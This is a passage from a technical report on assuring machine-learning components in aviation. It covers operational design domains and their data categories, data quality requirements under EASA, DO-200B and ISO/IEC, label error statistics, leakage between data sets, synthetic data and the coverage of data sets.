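A data point's category therefore depends on the domain against which it is judged. A takeoff at Mach 0.4 from the lowest runway is a legitimate but extreme case for the constituent, but the model was not trained for it, so another part of the constituent has to produce the answer. If a tester recorded the point only as an "outlier", a reader might think the system could ignore it.

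The inlier in the example comes from a scaling error. An airplane at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is far outside the takeoff domain, but faulty data preparation changes the altitude value to 2,000 feet. The model accepts the input and responds as if the airplane were at 2,000 feet.

The novelty is at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, where the model responds as if the Mach number were 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues attribute this to air temperature, which the two-parameter ODD leaves out. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true speed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. This effect is real but much smaller than the example implies. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so for temperature alone to explain the gap, it would have to rise by a factor of (0.3/0.225)², or about 1.8. That would take the air at 14,000 feet from its usual −13°C to about 190°C.

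### Effects and mitigations

For each combination of category and location, Kaakai and colleagues give examples of what might go wrong and how designers could limit it. They do not present these lists as a complete analysis.

| Data met in operation | Possible effect | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, in-sample | Poor performance on particular known inputs | Detect those inputs and switch to a backup, or block or replace them |
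| Nominal, out-of-sample | Poor performance in some regions of the ODD | Monitor for those regions and for drift in the data; switch to another function; check the range of outputs |
| Edge case or feasible corner case | Model malfunction | Monitor for extreme values; keep the aircraft inside its envelope and switch to a backup |
| Outlier for the model, inside the constituent's ODD | Model malfunction | Filter, flag or replace the input; use another function; review outliers to see whether the ODD should change |
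| Anything outside the constituent's ODD | Constituent malfunction | Filter the input in the surrounding subsystem; use a function without machine learning |
| Inlier | Incorrect response or model malfunction | Compare inputs from independent, dissimilar sources |
| Novelty | Incorrect response or model malfunction | Look harder for missing parameters during development; block or replace outputs that are out of range |

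Novelties are the hardest to handle. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect them in flight, because anyone who knew which feature to monitor would already have added it to the ODD. A check on the output can catch a wrong answer only if the answer is also implausible. For the cruise adviser, the guard that rejects unreachable levels would catch some bad advice caused by an unlisted parameter, but it would pass a level that is reachable but wasteful.

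They also require that training data contain no outliers, inliers or novelties. A team can remove outliers by comparing each record with the ODD and find some inliers by tracing records back to their source. It cannot remove novelties that depend on a parameter nobody has thought of, so nobody can verify that the data contain none of these.

### Problems with the definitions

The definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at an extreme value. Every edge case has exactly one, so every edge case would also be a corner case, yet Kaakai and colleagues call the categories disjoint for any given allocation. They probably meant "two or more". In their example, they classify (0.1, 0 ft), with one extreme value, as an edge case for the model and (0.4, 0 ft), with two, as a corner case. Elsewhere, they describe infeasible corner cases as points where two or more parameters take extreme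 values.

Even this reading is ambiguous when a domain has more than two parameters, because the definition also places feasible corner cases at the vertices, where every parameter is at an extreme. A box with six parameters has 64 vertices, plus 652 combinations in which two to five parameters are at a minimum or maximum and the others are in between. The definition can be read either to count all of these combinations as corner cases or to leave them without a category. An applicant who promises to test every corner case should therefore say which reading applies.

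The definitions are harder to apply when the domain is not a box. Kaakai and colleagues draw the takeoff domain as an irregular pentagon and place (0, 15,000 ft) outside it, so a sloping side presumably cuts off that corner. A point halfway along that side is on the boundary, not in the interior, but it does not meet the definition of an edge case or a corner case because neither its Mach number nor its altitude is at the end of its range. Recorded data also rarely lie exactly on a boundary. The definitions include no margin, so a team would have to choose one, for example by treating everything from Mach 0.38 to 0.4 as an edge case.

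A computer can tell whether a point is an outlier or an edge case from its values and the ODD, but it cannot identify inliers or novelties this way. The faulty record at Mach 0.35 and 2,000 feet has the same values as a real takeoff there, and only its history distinguishes the two. A novelty looks nominal until somebody identifies the missing parameter. The inlier and novelty categories help explain failures and plan reviews, but they cannot be used to sort a data set automatically.

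Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories still need a formal definition, partly so that someone can check whether they cover the whole ODD. The list has also changed since then. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists the draft standard's categories of non-nominal data as outliers, edge or corner cases, singularities and novelties, without inliers.

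### Domains for camera images

The takeoff function has two parameters, and the aircraft has instruments that measure both. A runway detector receives an image with perhaps a million pixels. Treating each pixel as a parameter that ranges from black to white would make the categories meaningless. Random noise would be inside the domain, since every pixel is within its range, and a single pure white pixel would make an ordinary photograph an edge case.

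Cappi and colleagues start from the geometry of a landing instead. Their system-level ODD is a cone of approach positions and attitudes with six parameters:

- distance along the ground to the aiming point on the runway, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles
- vertical angle of the path, from −2.2° to −3.8°
- lateral angle of the path, from −4° to 4°
- yaw and roll of the airplane, each from −10° to 10°
- pitch of the airplane, from −8° to 0°

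They then simplify the detector's task with three restrictions. The runway must have the usual stripes at its threshold, the airplane may be in the approach cone of only one runway, and the whole runway must be visible. They want the system engineers to review such restrictions. This matters because the visibility rule, for example, removes part of the cone. The near end of the cone is 0.08 nautical miles (about 148 metres) from the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. An airplane there has already passed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera cannot show all of it.

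The detector's own ODD is at first "the infinite set of all images" that a camera could record during a landing at a very large number of runways. Cappi and colleagues call this definition unusable and refine it in two ways.

The first is geometry. A team can use the camera's position and focal length to calculate where the runway will appear in the image for every position in the cone. A runway 45 metres wide spans about half a degree of the view from 3 nautical miles and about 5 degrees from 0.3, so a range of distances corresponds to a range of runway sizes in the image. Weather conditions correspond to a range and distribution of brightness and contrast, which may differ between airports.

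The second route is to ask experts which features matter. Primary concepts are features a person needs to recognise a runway, such as its four-sided shape and main markings. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, may help but can be absent. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation, should have no influence. Quaternary concepts, such as the cars and central divider on a highway, rule a runway out. The lists depend on distance, since nobody can read the runway number from several kilometres away.

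The available data also shaped the domain. The team generated its images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team limited the ODD to clear daylight. It later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made the limit unnecessary. The takeoff model's limit of 0 feet also came from missing data rather than an operational need.

A list of what can appear in an image will never be complete, however much it is refined. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on automated driving, acknowledges that nobody can list every situation, and argues that a tree of conditions is too simple a description because it cannot capture the logical relationships between objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing, argues that in most cases people use learned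 models because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

If that is right, the scheme is weakest for the applications that need it most. An image's category is clear with respect to the six geometric parameters. For example, an image taken from 3 nautical miles is an edge case. But an image that is unusual in some other way, such as one showing an odd reflection or fresh tar on the surface, may be a novelty that nobody recognizes until the model fails. The concept lists offer a partial remedy. Explainability methods can indicate which parts of an image influenced the detector, so a team can find out whether the detector relies on vegetation without listing every kind of vegetation. Cappi and colleagues treat such reliance as a bias that the team should remove by changing the data or retraining.

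### Deriving a domain from the system or from the data

EASA states what an ODD should contain but prescribes no method for writing one. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed one. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, begin with a description of how people will use the system. From this they write the OD as a table of included and excluded conditions, break the system down into functions, and identify which functions a learned constituent will perform. They then derive the constituent's ODD:

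1. Go through the OD and decide whether each attribute matters to the constituent's function, either as a physical range or because it affects how the data are distributed.
2. Convert the remaining attributes into quantities that the constituent receives.
3. Add the characteristics of the sensors.
4. Add concepts from the field that the OD lacks, with the help of experts or a diagram of the objects involved and their relations.
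5. Look for further attributes in standards and existing data sets.
6. Have experts check whether the result is correct and complete.

The method was tried on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of collisions and uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice. Its vertical part, VCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. The system's OD has 37 rows, and the ODD for VCAS has 16. The ODD omits latitude and longitude because they do not affect the advice. It also replaces absolute altitude with altitude relative to the other aircraft, whose range follows from the OD. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at the maximum of 5,000 feet per minute, their relative altitude changes by 10,000 feet per minute. The system looks ahead at most 60 seconds, so the relative altitude runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

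Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for the horizontal part with a six-parameter ODD from MLEAP, a research consortium. The MLEAP version does not restrict the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could enter the data set unnoticed. It also lacks distributions, which they say EASA requires. Their own ODD is also missing some distributions, because they fill them in only for attributes with a single fixed value and leave the others until they have data.

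One of those fixed values is the pilot's reaction time, which the developers set to 0 seconds to match earlier research. Taken literally, this puts every flight with a human pilot outside the domain. The method made the assumption explicit, so a reviewer can object to it, but did not stop the developers from making it.

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the table format also cannot express conditions that involve several parameters or change over time. It can therefore represent the box of parameter ranges, but not the dependencies within it that EASA wants.

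A second DLR method avoids the box altogether by building the domain from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give each recorded condition xᵢ a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls toward 0 with distance. They combine the scores for a new condition x as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

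If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The team sets this threshold using held-back recorded data, so that the domain wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of that data. If the team also has examples of conditions outside the domain, it narrows the nearby curves until these examples score low enough.

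The resulting domain can have slopes, curves and holes. In one test with VCAS data, the researchers left out a region and measured how much of it each method wrongly included. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, accepted 55% of the points in the region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers supplied the region's points as examples to exclude.

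The method also rejects many valid points. With a threshold that allowed it to exclude 10% of the held-back data, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for VCAS and 46% for the horizontal system, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known domain. More than 99% of the points it accepted were valid.

Christensen and colleagues warn that the domain their method produces reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. They intend the method to support expert judgment. Werner and colleagues find it unclear whether EASA would accept a constituent ODD based on collected data.

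EASA has good reason to hesitate, because if a team derives the ODD from its data and then checks whether the same data cover the ODD, the data will pass almost automatically. The derived domain would be more useful for monitoring the system in service, where it would at least flag conditions for which the model had no data.

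## Data quality requirements

Once a team has defined an ODD, it must specify the quality it requires of data from that domain. Aviation already has a data quality standard, DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe), but it was written for the databases that aircraft carry, which hold navigation, terrain, obstacle and airport map data. These data pass from the state that publishes them, through data suppliers and avionics manufacturers, to the airline. EUROCAE's *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024) is a newer edition, ED-76B, but EASA based its requirements for learned components on ED-76A.

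### What DO-200B checks

The FAA advisory circular *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) lists seven characteristics of data quality: accuracy, resolution, assurance level (confidence that nothing has corrupted the data), timeliness, completeness, traceability and format. The parties in the data chain agree on a data quality requirement (DQR) for each characteristic, and each party shows that its processing keeps the data within the DQRs.

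When a supplier applies for acceptance, the FAA evaluates these requirements and the supplier's processes. It does not ask anyone to verify the data in the database, so airlines can load updates without a new approval each time. The end user remains ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data suit their purpose.

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, examines whether DO-200B could serve for training data. It concludes that compliance "does not say anything about the data themselves". Suppose a team processes flight records for the cruise adviser under DO-200B. Every weight is accurate, every file is intact and every record is traceable to a flight, but all the records come from lightly loaded airplanes. The team can still comply, unless somebody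 wrote a completeness requirement that calls for heavy ones. DO-200B does not explain how to write that requirement for a learning task.

Picard and colleagues give three reasons why such requirements are easy to write for a navigation database and hard to write for training data:

- The precision needed for a runway's coordinates follows from the required precision of the flight path and from the algorithm that computes the path. In machine learning the algorithm itself comes from the data, so engineers cannot make this calculation.
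- A navigation database is complete if it contains, for example, all runways and taxiways of all airports in France. The possible camera images of those runways are infinite, so a team has to replace strict completeness with a statistical criterion.
- Navigation data are inputs to a program that engineers can analyse separately. They could show that a flight computer never commands more than a certain bank angle, whatever its database contains. Training data largely determine what the program does, and may be the only full specification of it.

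The third difference also affects updates. When a team retrains a network on new data, it gets a different program and has to verify it again, while an airline can load new navigation data without changing the program.

### The 2020 proposal

Picard and colleagues developed their alternative on a camera system that reads light signals for trains. The model takes an image and a box around the signal and outputs the signal's state. Railways assign signalling their highest safety level, roughly equivalent to level A in aviation. The proposal has three documents.

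The Dataset Definition Standard applies to every project and collects general recommendations from machine learning, about 50 in its first version. These include recording data with equipment as close as possible to the equipment used in service, and justifying why any class of object appears more or less often in the data than in operation.

The Dataset Requirement Specification applies these recommendations to one system and adds the requirements that come from the system itself. The team has to decide which features of the world matter. The system's requirements may include "day and night", which a team could express as a range of light levels, but they probably omit the phase of the moon. Picard and colleagues suggest following the optical path from the light source to the sensor and listing everything that could change the image, including rain, camera vibration and the bank angle of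 the track, which tilts the signal in the picture. Asking train drivers is useful but insufficient, because a feature that does not affect people, such as temperature, may affect a model.

The Dataset Verification Plan describes how to check each requirement. The team should write it before collecting any data, since the checks may need information that training does not. For example, low sun causes long shadows and lens flare, so the specification sets how many images are needed at each sun elevation. A program can calculate the elevation for each image only if the camera recorded its position and the time.

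A data set passes the sun check if the error in each elevation category is at most 10%. Picard and colleagues do not say whether this is a share of the category or a number of percentage points. If 5% of the images should show a very low sun, the first reading allows 4.5% to 5.5%. The second allows 0% to 15%, so a data set with no such images would pass. A DQR therefore has to state its error formula as well as its limit.

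Experts in the application, in cameras and other sensors, and in machine learning share the work. Picard and colleagues consider it bad practice to use off-the-shelf data or recording equipment, as is common in machine learning, because the team may not know how the equipment changed the data.

### EASA's list

In objective DA-04, EASA asks applicants to write DQRs for all the data they use to train and test a constituent. Its suggested means of compliance applies them to each type of data that represents an ODD parameter. The applicant for the cruise adviser would therefore write separate requirements for weight, temperature and wind.

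Most of the list comes from DO-200B. EASA adds the quality of annotations (labels), the independence of the data sets and the representativeness of the data. EASA defines some terms but lets the applicant choose the measures, so the measures and failures here are examples.

| Requirement | Meaning | Possible measure | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recorded values are close to the true ones | Error against a calibrated instrument | A temperature probe reads 3°C too high on every flight |
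| Resolution | The data express small enough differences | Step between neighbouring values; pixels across the runway | The recorder rounds weight to the nearest 5 tonnes |
| Annotation quality | The labels are correct | Share of wrong labels in a re-checked sample | Annotators mark a taxiway as the runway |
| Integrity | Nothing has corrupted the data in storage, processing or transmission | Checksums compared after every transfer | An interrupted copy leaves half of an image grey |
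| Traceability | The team can determine the origin of each record and every change to it | Share of records that the team can regenerate from the source | Nobody knows which flight an image came from |
| Timeliness | The data apply to the period of intended use | Share of records older than the last relevant change | An airport repaints its runway after the team has filmed it |
| Relevance | The data support the intended use | Share of records from the right aircraft type and inside the ODD | The records include airplanes with a different engine |
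| Format | The data have the declared structure and units | Share of records that pass an automatic format check | A file gives altitude in metres instead of feet |
| Independence | The test data are separate from the data used in development | Number of flights that appear in more than one set | Images from one approach are in both the training and the test set |

Completeness and representativeness, which EASA places under relevance, need tests of their own.

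The requirements can also conflict. EASA asks for any necessary manipulation of the data, such as anonymisation, to be specified. If a team protects the crew's privacy by deleting dates, tail numbers and flight numbers, it can no longer trace the records or keep each flight within one data set. A coded flight number, with the key held by someone outside the team, would protect the crew and still allow both.

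Data from outside the company cause a similar problem. EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage, such as the arrival of a weather office's files, as the data's origin if the applicant explains how the source managed the data before then. This is reasonable for a weather office that keeps good records, but an applicant can rarely explain the history of runway photographs collected from the internet.

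### What the ISO/IEC measures can compute

Other industries have a general standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its European edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives measures for 23 data quality characteristics. Most measures are a ratio A/B, where B is the number of items a requirement applies to and A is the number of those that meet it.

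The ratio is simple to calculate once someone has decided which items meet the requirement. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations hardly use the ISO/IEC measures because the standards don't specify how to make this decision. They sorted the measures into those that a computer can calculate from the data alone, those that also need a parameter (from an expert, a chosen method or clean reference data) and those that need human judgement each time.

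| EASA requirement | Closest ISO/IEC measure | What it needs or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Semantic data accuracy; data accuracy range | Reference data, or limits from an expert |
| Resolution | Precision of data values | The data alone |
| Annotation quality | Label completeness | The data alone, but it counts missing labels, not wrong ones |
| Integrity | None by this name | – |
| Traceability | A characteristic by this name | No measure on the data themselves in Jung and colleagues' list |
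| Timeliness | Feature and record currentness | An age limit from an expert |
| Relevance | Feature and record relevance; representativeness ratio | Reference data or an expert; human judgement for the ratio |
| Format | Data format consistency | Reference data |
| Independence | Sample independency | A chosen method |

EASA uses "timeliness" to mean that the data still apply when the aircraft flies. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, as Jung and colleagues give it, timeliness is how soon data become available after the event, and "currentness" means that data have the right age. An applicant who reports ISO/IEC timeliness to EASA would therefore not be showing that the data still apply.

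Jung and colleagues wrote a software library of 20 measures that learn their parameters from clean data, and tested 15 of them on a table of hospital records with deliberate errors. Some of the results are relevant to flight data. When they divided half of the numbers in two columns by 100 to simulate a unit error, the range check did not detect the errors because the smaller numbers were still within the permitted range. This is the inlier problem from the takeoff example. An outlier check detected some of the errors. A large language model that checked each value in the context of its record detected most of them, but it needs one request per cell, or about 33 million for a table of 745,380 patients. Another measure's score improved as the data got worse, because it counts values that occur only once and misspellings create such values.

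The method also assumes that a clean reference data set exists. Jung and colleagues point out that errors or gaps in the reference data carry over to the measures, so a check on permitted values accepts a wrong value that also occurs in the reference data and rejects a correct one that does not. A hospital may have years of reliable records, but a team building the first runway detector for an aircraft has nothing comparable.

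Applicants can choose from many data quality measures but lack a reason to set a particular limit for any of them. According to heise's *Data quality*, a catalogue from the BSI, Germany's information security office, defines ten criteria and maps them to 143 metrics and methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data Quality Evaluation Tool* checks image data for duplicates and faulty annotations and converts the results into ISO measures.

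### Making and checking labels

A model learns mistakes from wrong labels in its training data, and wrong labels in the test data cause correct answers to be scored as errors. EASA therefore wants special attention paid to the labels used as "ground truth".

People or software can label the data, but according to EASA they have to follow annotation requirements that the applicant creates, refines and reviews. For a runway detector, these requirements have to specify, among other things, whether the box around the runway includes the paved area before the threshold, where to place an edge that is covered by snow, and what to do if haze makes the runway barely visible. Without a rule for haze, some annotators will guess where the runway is and others will mark the image as empty, and the model will learn a mixture of the two.

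Teams usually check such rules by giving the same images to two annotators and comparing the results. The plain share of matching answers can mislead. Suppose 90% of the images contain a runway and two annotators each answer "runway" for 90% of them at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images without looking at any. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

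kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators agree on 95% of the images, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The same pixel error lowers it more for small boxes. If two annotators draw boxes of 20 by 10 pixels and one is 2 pixels further to the right, the result is 180/220, or 0.82. For boxes of 200 by 100 pixels, the same 2-pixel difference gives 0.98. A single limit of 0.9 would therefore reject careful labels of distant runways and accept careless labels of near ones.

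Agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are correct, because they can follow the same bad rule. Comparing their labels helps most against random errors. If each annotator is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 0.7%. If each is wrong on 1%, the vote is wrong on about 0.03%. In practice, mistakes cluster on the difficult images, so voting helps less than this calculation predicts.

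If an applicant outsources labelling, EASA expects the applicant to set the data quality requirements (DQRs) that the supplier must meet. The applicant also needs a way to check the delivered labels. If an expert re-checks n random labels and finds no errors, the applicant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Finding no errors in 3,000 labels can therefore support an error-rate limit of 0.1%, provided the expert makes fewer mistakes than the supplier.

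### When the labels are worse than the model

Suppose a function must answer correctly in 99.9% of cases, and its test set has 10,000 images, each with a yes-or-no label. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will disagree with those 100 labels and score 99%. The requirement allows only 10 disagreements, so the perfect model fails.

More generally, if a model is right with probability a, a label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the expected score is

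a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term covers the images where both the model and the label are wrong and therefore agree.

| Model's true accuracy | Expected score with 1% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.00% |
| 99.9% | 98.90% |
| 99% | 98.02% |

With 10,000 images, chance typically moves the score by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as the difference in score between a perfect model and one that only just meets the requirement. Lowering the pass mark to 98.9% would therefore not let the team tell the two apart.

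A model can score 99.9% on this test set only if it repeats at least 90 of the 100 wrong labels. That can happen if the label errors are systematic and the same annotators labelled the training data under the same faulty rule, for example one that counts a wide taxiway as a runway. The model then learns the rule and scores close to 100% even though it is wrong on about 1% of the images. If the label errors are random, a good model won't repeat most of them, so it can fail the test.

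The team can re-check every image on which the model and the label disagree and correct the label where it is wrong. This removes most random errors but misses images on which both are wrong in the same way, so the team should also re-check a random sample of the images on which they agree. Keeping label errors to a tenth of the permitted 0.1% would allow at most one wrong label in 10,000. Demonstrating that by sampling would take about 30,000 error-free checks, three times the size of the test set, so the team would have to re-check every label, preferably more than once.

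### Independence and leakage

For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. For low-criticality applications, it might accept some overlap. If 10% of the test images are also in the training set and the model has memorised them, the measured error rate will be about a tenth too low, so a miss rate of 5% would appear as 4.5%.

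For images from video, requiring "no common data point" between the training and test sets is not enough. Picard and colleagues warn that nearly identical frames can end up in both sets, which makes the results too optimistic. An airplane flying at 140 knots takes about 75 seconds to pass through Cappi and colleagues' approach cone, during which a camera recording 30 frames per second takes about 2,250 images. Between two frames the airplane moves 2.4 metres, which makes the runway look 0.04% larger at the far end of the cone. If the team assigns 80% of the frames to training at random, 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, so the test will mostly measure how well the model remembers its training images.

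The remedy is to assign each whole flight to a single set. Some cases require larger groups, because two flights to the same airport on the same morning have the same light, snow and parked airplanes. The right grouping depends on what the team wants to claim. If the ODD names ten airports and the data cover all ten, holding back whole flights is a fair test. If the ODD includes airports that the team has never filmed, the team has to hold back whole airports.

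Grouping also shows how little data the team has. A hundred approaches give 225,000 images, but images from one approach tend to fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the number of independent images to which they are equivalent:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m the number per approach, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two images from the same approach. With ρ = 0.5, the 225,000 images provide about as much information as 200 independent images.

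Leaks can also occur while the team prepares the data. EASA places splitting the data into three sets last, after cleaning it, scaling it and creating altered copies. A team that follows this order may fill gaps with an average that includes the test data, or put an image in the training set and a cropped copy of it in the test set. The first leak is usually small, but the second can be severe. A team can avoid both by deciding early which flights belong to which set and calculating every average and scaling factor from the training flights only.

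### Using a test set more than once

Repeated testing also weakens independence, as in the earlier example of the 20 runway detectors. Whoever holds the test set can limit this by revealing only whether a version passed.

Suppose a detector must miss fewer than 0.1% of runways, and a version passes if it misses none in 3,000 test images. A version that misses exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 such versions with independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 6,000 images, each version's chance falls to 0.25%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is at most 5%. Doubling the test set to allow for 20 attempts requires far fewer images than collecting 20 new test sets.

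The calculation holds only if the developers learn nothing from each failed attempt except that it failed. If they see which images the detector missed, they need new data. A DQR on independence could therefore state who holds the test set, what they may reveal and how many attempts its size allows.

### Synthetic data and surrogate models

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to record. EASA would ideally like test data to come from the real world, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope.

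Synthetic images do not need boxes drawn by hand, because the simulator placed the runway and can give the exact position of every corner. However, the images may lack glare, tyre marks or the noise of a real sensor. ISO/IEC (2025) uses the term fidelity for the degree to which a simulation reproduces a real object or condition in a measurable way. A team can measure fidelity by recreating some recorded approaches in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors on the real and simulated versions.

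The team should also report results for synthetic and real images separately. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test images are synthetic, and the detector misses 0.1% of the synthetic images but 2% of the 1,000 real ones. The combined miss rate is 0.29%, which doesn't describe performance on either set. If the training images came from the same simulator, the low miss rate on synthetic images may only show that the detector has learned how the simulator draws runways.

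EASA prefers real test data but makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate an existing, slower model. Some of a surrogate's data sets, including the test set, may consist entirely of data from a high-fidelity model. The cruise adviser's network and the PYCASX networks, which imitate tables, are surrogates.

The exception makes sense because the original model defines the right answer. The team can run it on as many inputs as it likes, including inputs at the corners of the ODD, and get labels that match the original exactly. If the original is a table, the team can compare the network with every entry. But the test shows only that the network agrees with the original. If the cruise algorithm uses an outdated drag figure, the network will copy the error and still score perfectly. The applicant therefore needs separate evidence that the original is accurate throughout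 the ODD, and EASA's high-fidelity condition depends on that evidence.

### Does data quality predict behaviour?

One could accept all these definitions and still object that the limits are arbitrary. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the characteristics of data and a system's compliance with its requirements is "notoriously complex and difficult to establish", and that small biases can have nearly unpredictable effects. They do not derive their 10% tolerance for sun elevation from a signal-reading error rate, and nobody knows how to do so. Likewise, nobody can calculate how accurate the recorded engine power must be to keep the helicopter weight estimator's mean error below 3%.

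To measure how data errors affect a model, Jung and colleagues trained one on synthetic health records to predict which patients would fall, then corrupted up to half of the cells in the affected columns of the test data. The model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who fell above a random patient who did not, dropped from 0.879 to 0.776. The quality scores that reacted to the errors also fell with each increase in the error rate.

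This is evidence that the measures track something useful, but it does not provide a rule for setting limits, because at the highest error rate one score had fallen by 0.5 and another by 0.025 alongside the same loss of performance. The training data were clean throughout, so the experiment shows only how bad inputs affect a good model. To test the effect of bad training data, a team can damage its own, for instance by changing 1% of the labels, and retrain. The result will apply only to that model and that kind of damage. EASA names labelling errors among the disturbances to consider when checking the stability of the learning algorithm.

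Picard and colleagues suggest refining the data requirements along with the model, since nobody can judge in advance which features a model will be sensitive to. This is practical, but a team could relax a requirement until its existing data meet it. The safety assessors should therefore see each change, as they do for other derived requirements.

The objection is much weaker for the test set, because the effect of 1% wrong labels on a score, or of an overlap between two sets, can be calculated without knowing how the network works. A team can therefore derive limits for label errors, independence and test set size from the performance it has to demonstrate. Most limits for the training data remain engineering judgement, but a sound test set gives the team a chance to find out if that judgement was wrong.

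## Completeness and representativeness of data sets

Correct labels and a clean split do not help much if the flights in the test set do not reflect the conditions in which the system will operate. A presentation by EASA (2024) on the MLEAP research project calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much like those of the inputs the system will receive.

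A data set can be representative without being complete, and vice versa. Suppose that one flight in 50,000 takes a very heavy airplane through very cold air, and the team building the cruise adviser wants 10,000 flights. If the team picks them at random from airline records, the set will be representative but will have an 82% chance of containing no such flight. The team could instead divide weight and temperature into ten ranges each and collect 100 flights for each of the 100 combinations. That set is complete for both parameters, but very heavy airplanes in very cold air make up 1% of it, 500 times their share in service.

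Data specialists also use "completeness" to mean that no values are missing. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of MLEAP, calculates this for a list of 891 Titanic passengers. Only 8% of the values were missing, but 79% of the rows had at least one gap. A set of flight records can have no missing values and still contain no heavy airplanes, so an applicant should say which kind of completeness a score measures.

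### Sampling flights as they occur or by what is dangerous

A failure rate per flight is an average over flights as they occur, so the simplest way to estimate one is to test on a random sample of them. The trouble is that the sample will contain few of the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail. Suppose a runway detector misses 0.1% of runways in clear air and 10% in fog, and that 1% of approaches take place in fog. Its miss rate in service is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. The team can spend 10,000 test approaches in two ways:

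| | Approaches as they occur | Half in clear air, half in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in fog | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected misses in clear air | 10 | 5 |
| Expected misses in fog | 10 | 500 |
| Share of all approaches missed | 0.2% | 5.05% |
| Typical chance error in the fog miss rate | 3 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

The evenly split set measures performance in fog about seven times more precisely than the random sample, but its raw miss rate is 25 times too high. The team can correct this by weighting the clear-air result by 0.99 and the fog result by 0.01, which brings the estimate back to 0.2%. In this example, the weighted estimate is as precise as the random sample's.

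Oversampling therefore does little harm to a failure-rate estimate, provided the team knows how often each condition occurs. If 2% of approaches are really in fog, the true miss rate is 0.3% and the weighted estimate is a third too low. A random sample of real approaches would have included the extra fog even if nobody knew about it. It would also contain conditions nobody listed, such as fresh tar on a runway, in roughly their natural proportions, whereas a team can only oversample conditions it has thought of. This is a good reason to keep a random portion in the test set and report its results separately.

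Weighting does not solve the problem as neatly for training data. *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's findings by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, calls the trade-off necessary because a model learns rare cases properly only if developers amplify them. But a detector trained on equal amounts of fog and clear air may perform worse in clear air, where it will operate nearly all the time. The final report warns against improving performance on rare cases at the expense of common ones, and says developers should work out the balance from the ODD, then document and justify it.

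### Counting cells and pairs

The most direct test of completeness is to divide the range of each ODD parameter into bins, so that every combination of bins forms a box, or hypercube, and count the data points in each box to find empty ones. This works well for two parameters but quickly fails as more are added.

An operational design domain (ODD) with six parameters, each divided into ten bins, has a million cells. If a team spreads 100,000 data points uniformly at random, each cell has about a 90% chance of staying empty ((1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000). Even with better placement, 100,000 points could fill at most 10% of the cells. For a 95% chance of filling every cell by random sampling, the team would need about 17 million points.

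Looking at fewer parameters at a time makes the task feasible. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, so there are only 1,500 pair cells. The same 100,000 points give very different results depending on how many parameters the team considers together:

| Parameters considered together | Cells | Average points per cell | Cells left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | None |
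| 3 | 20,000 | 100 | None |
| 4 | 150,000 | 10 | About 7 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

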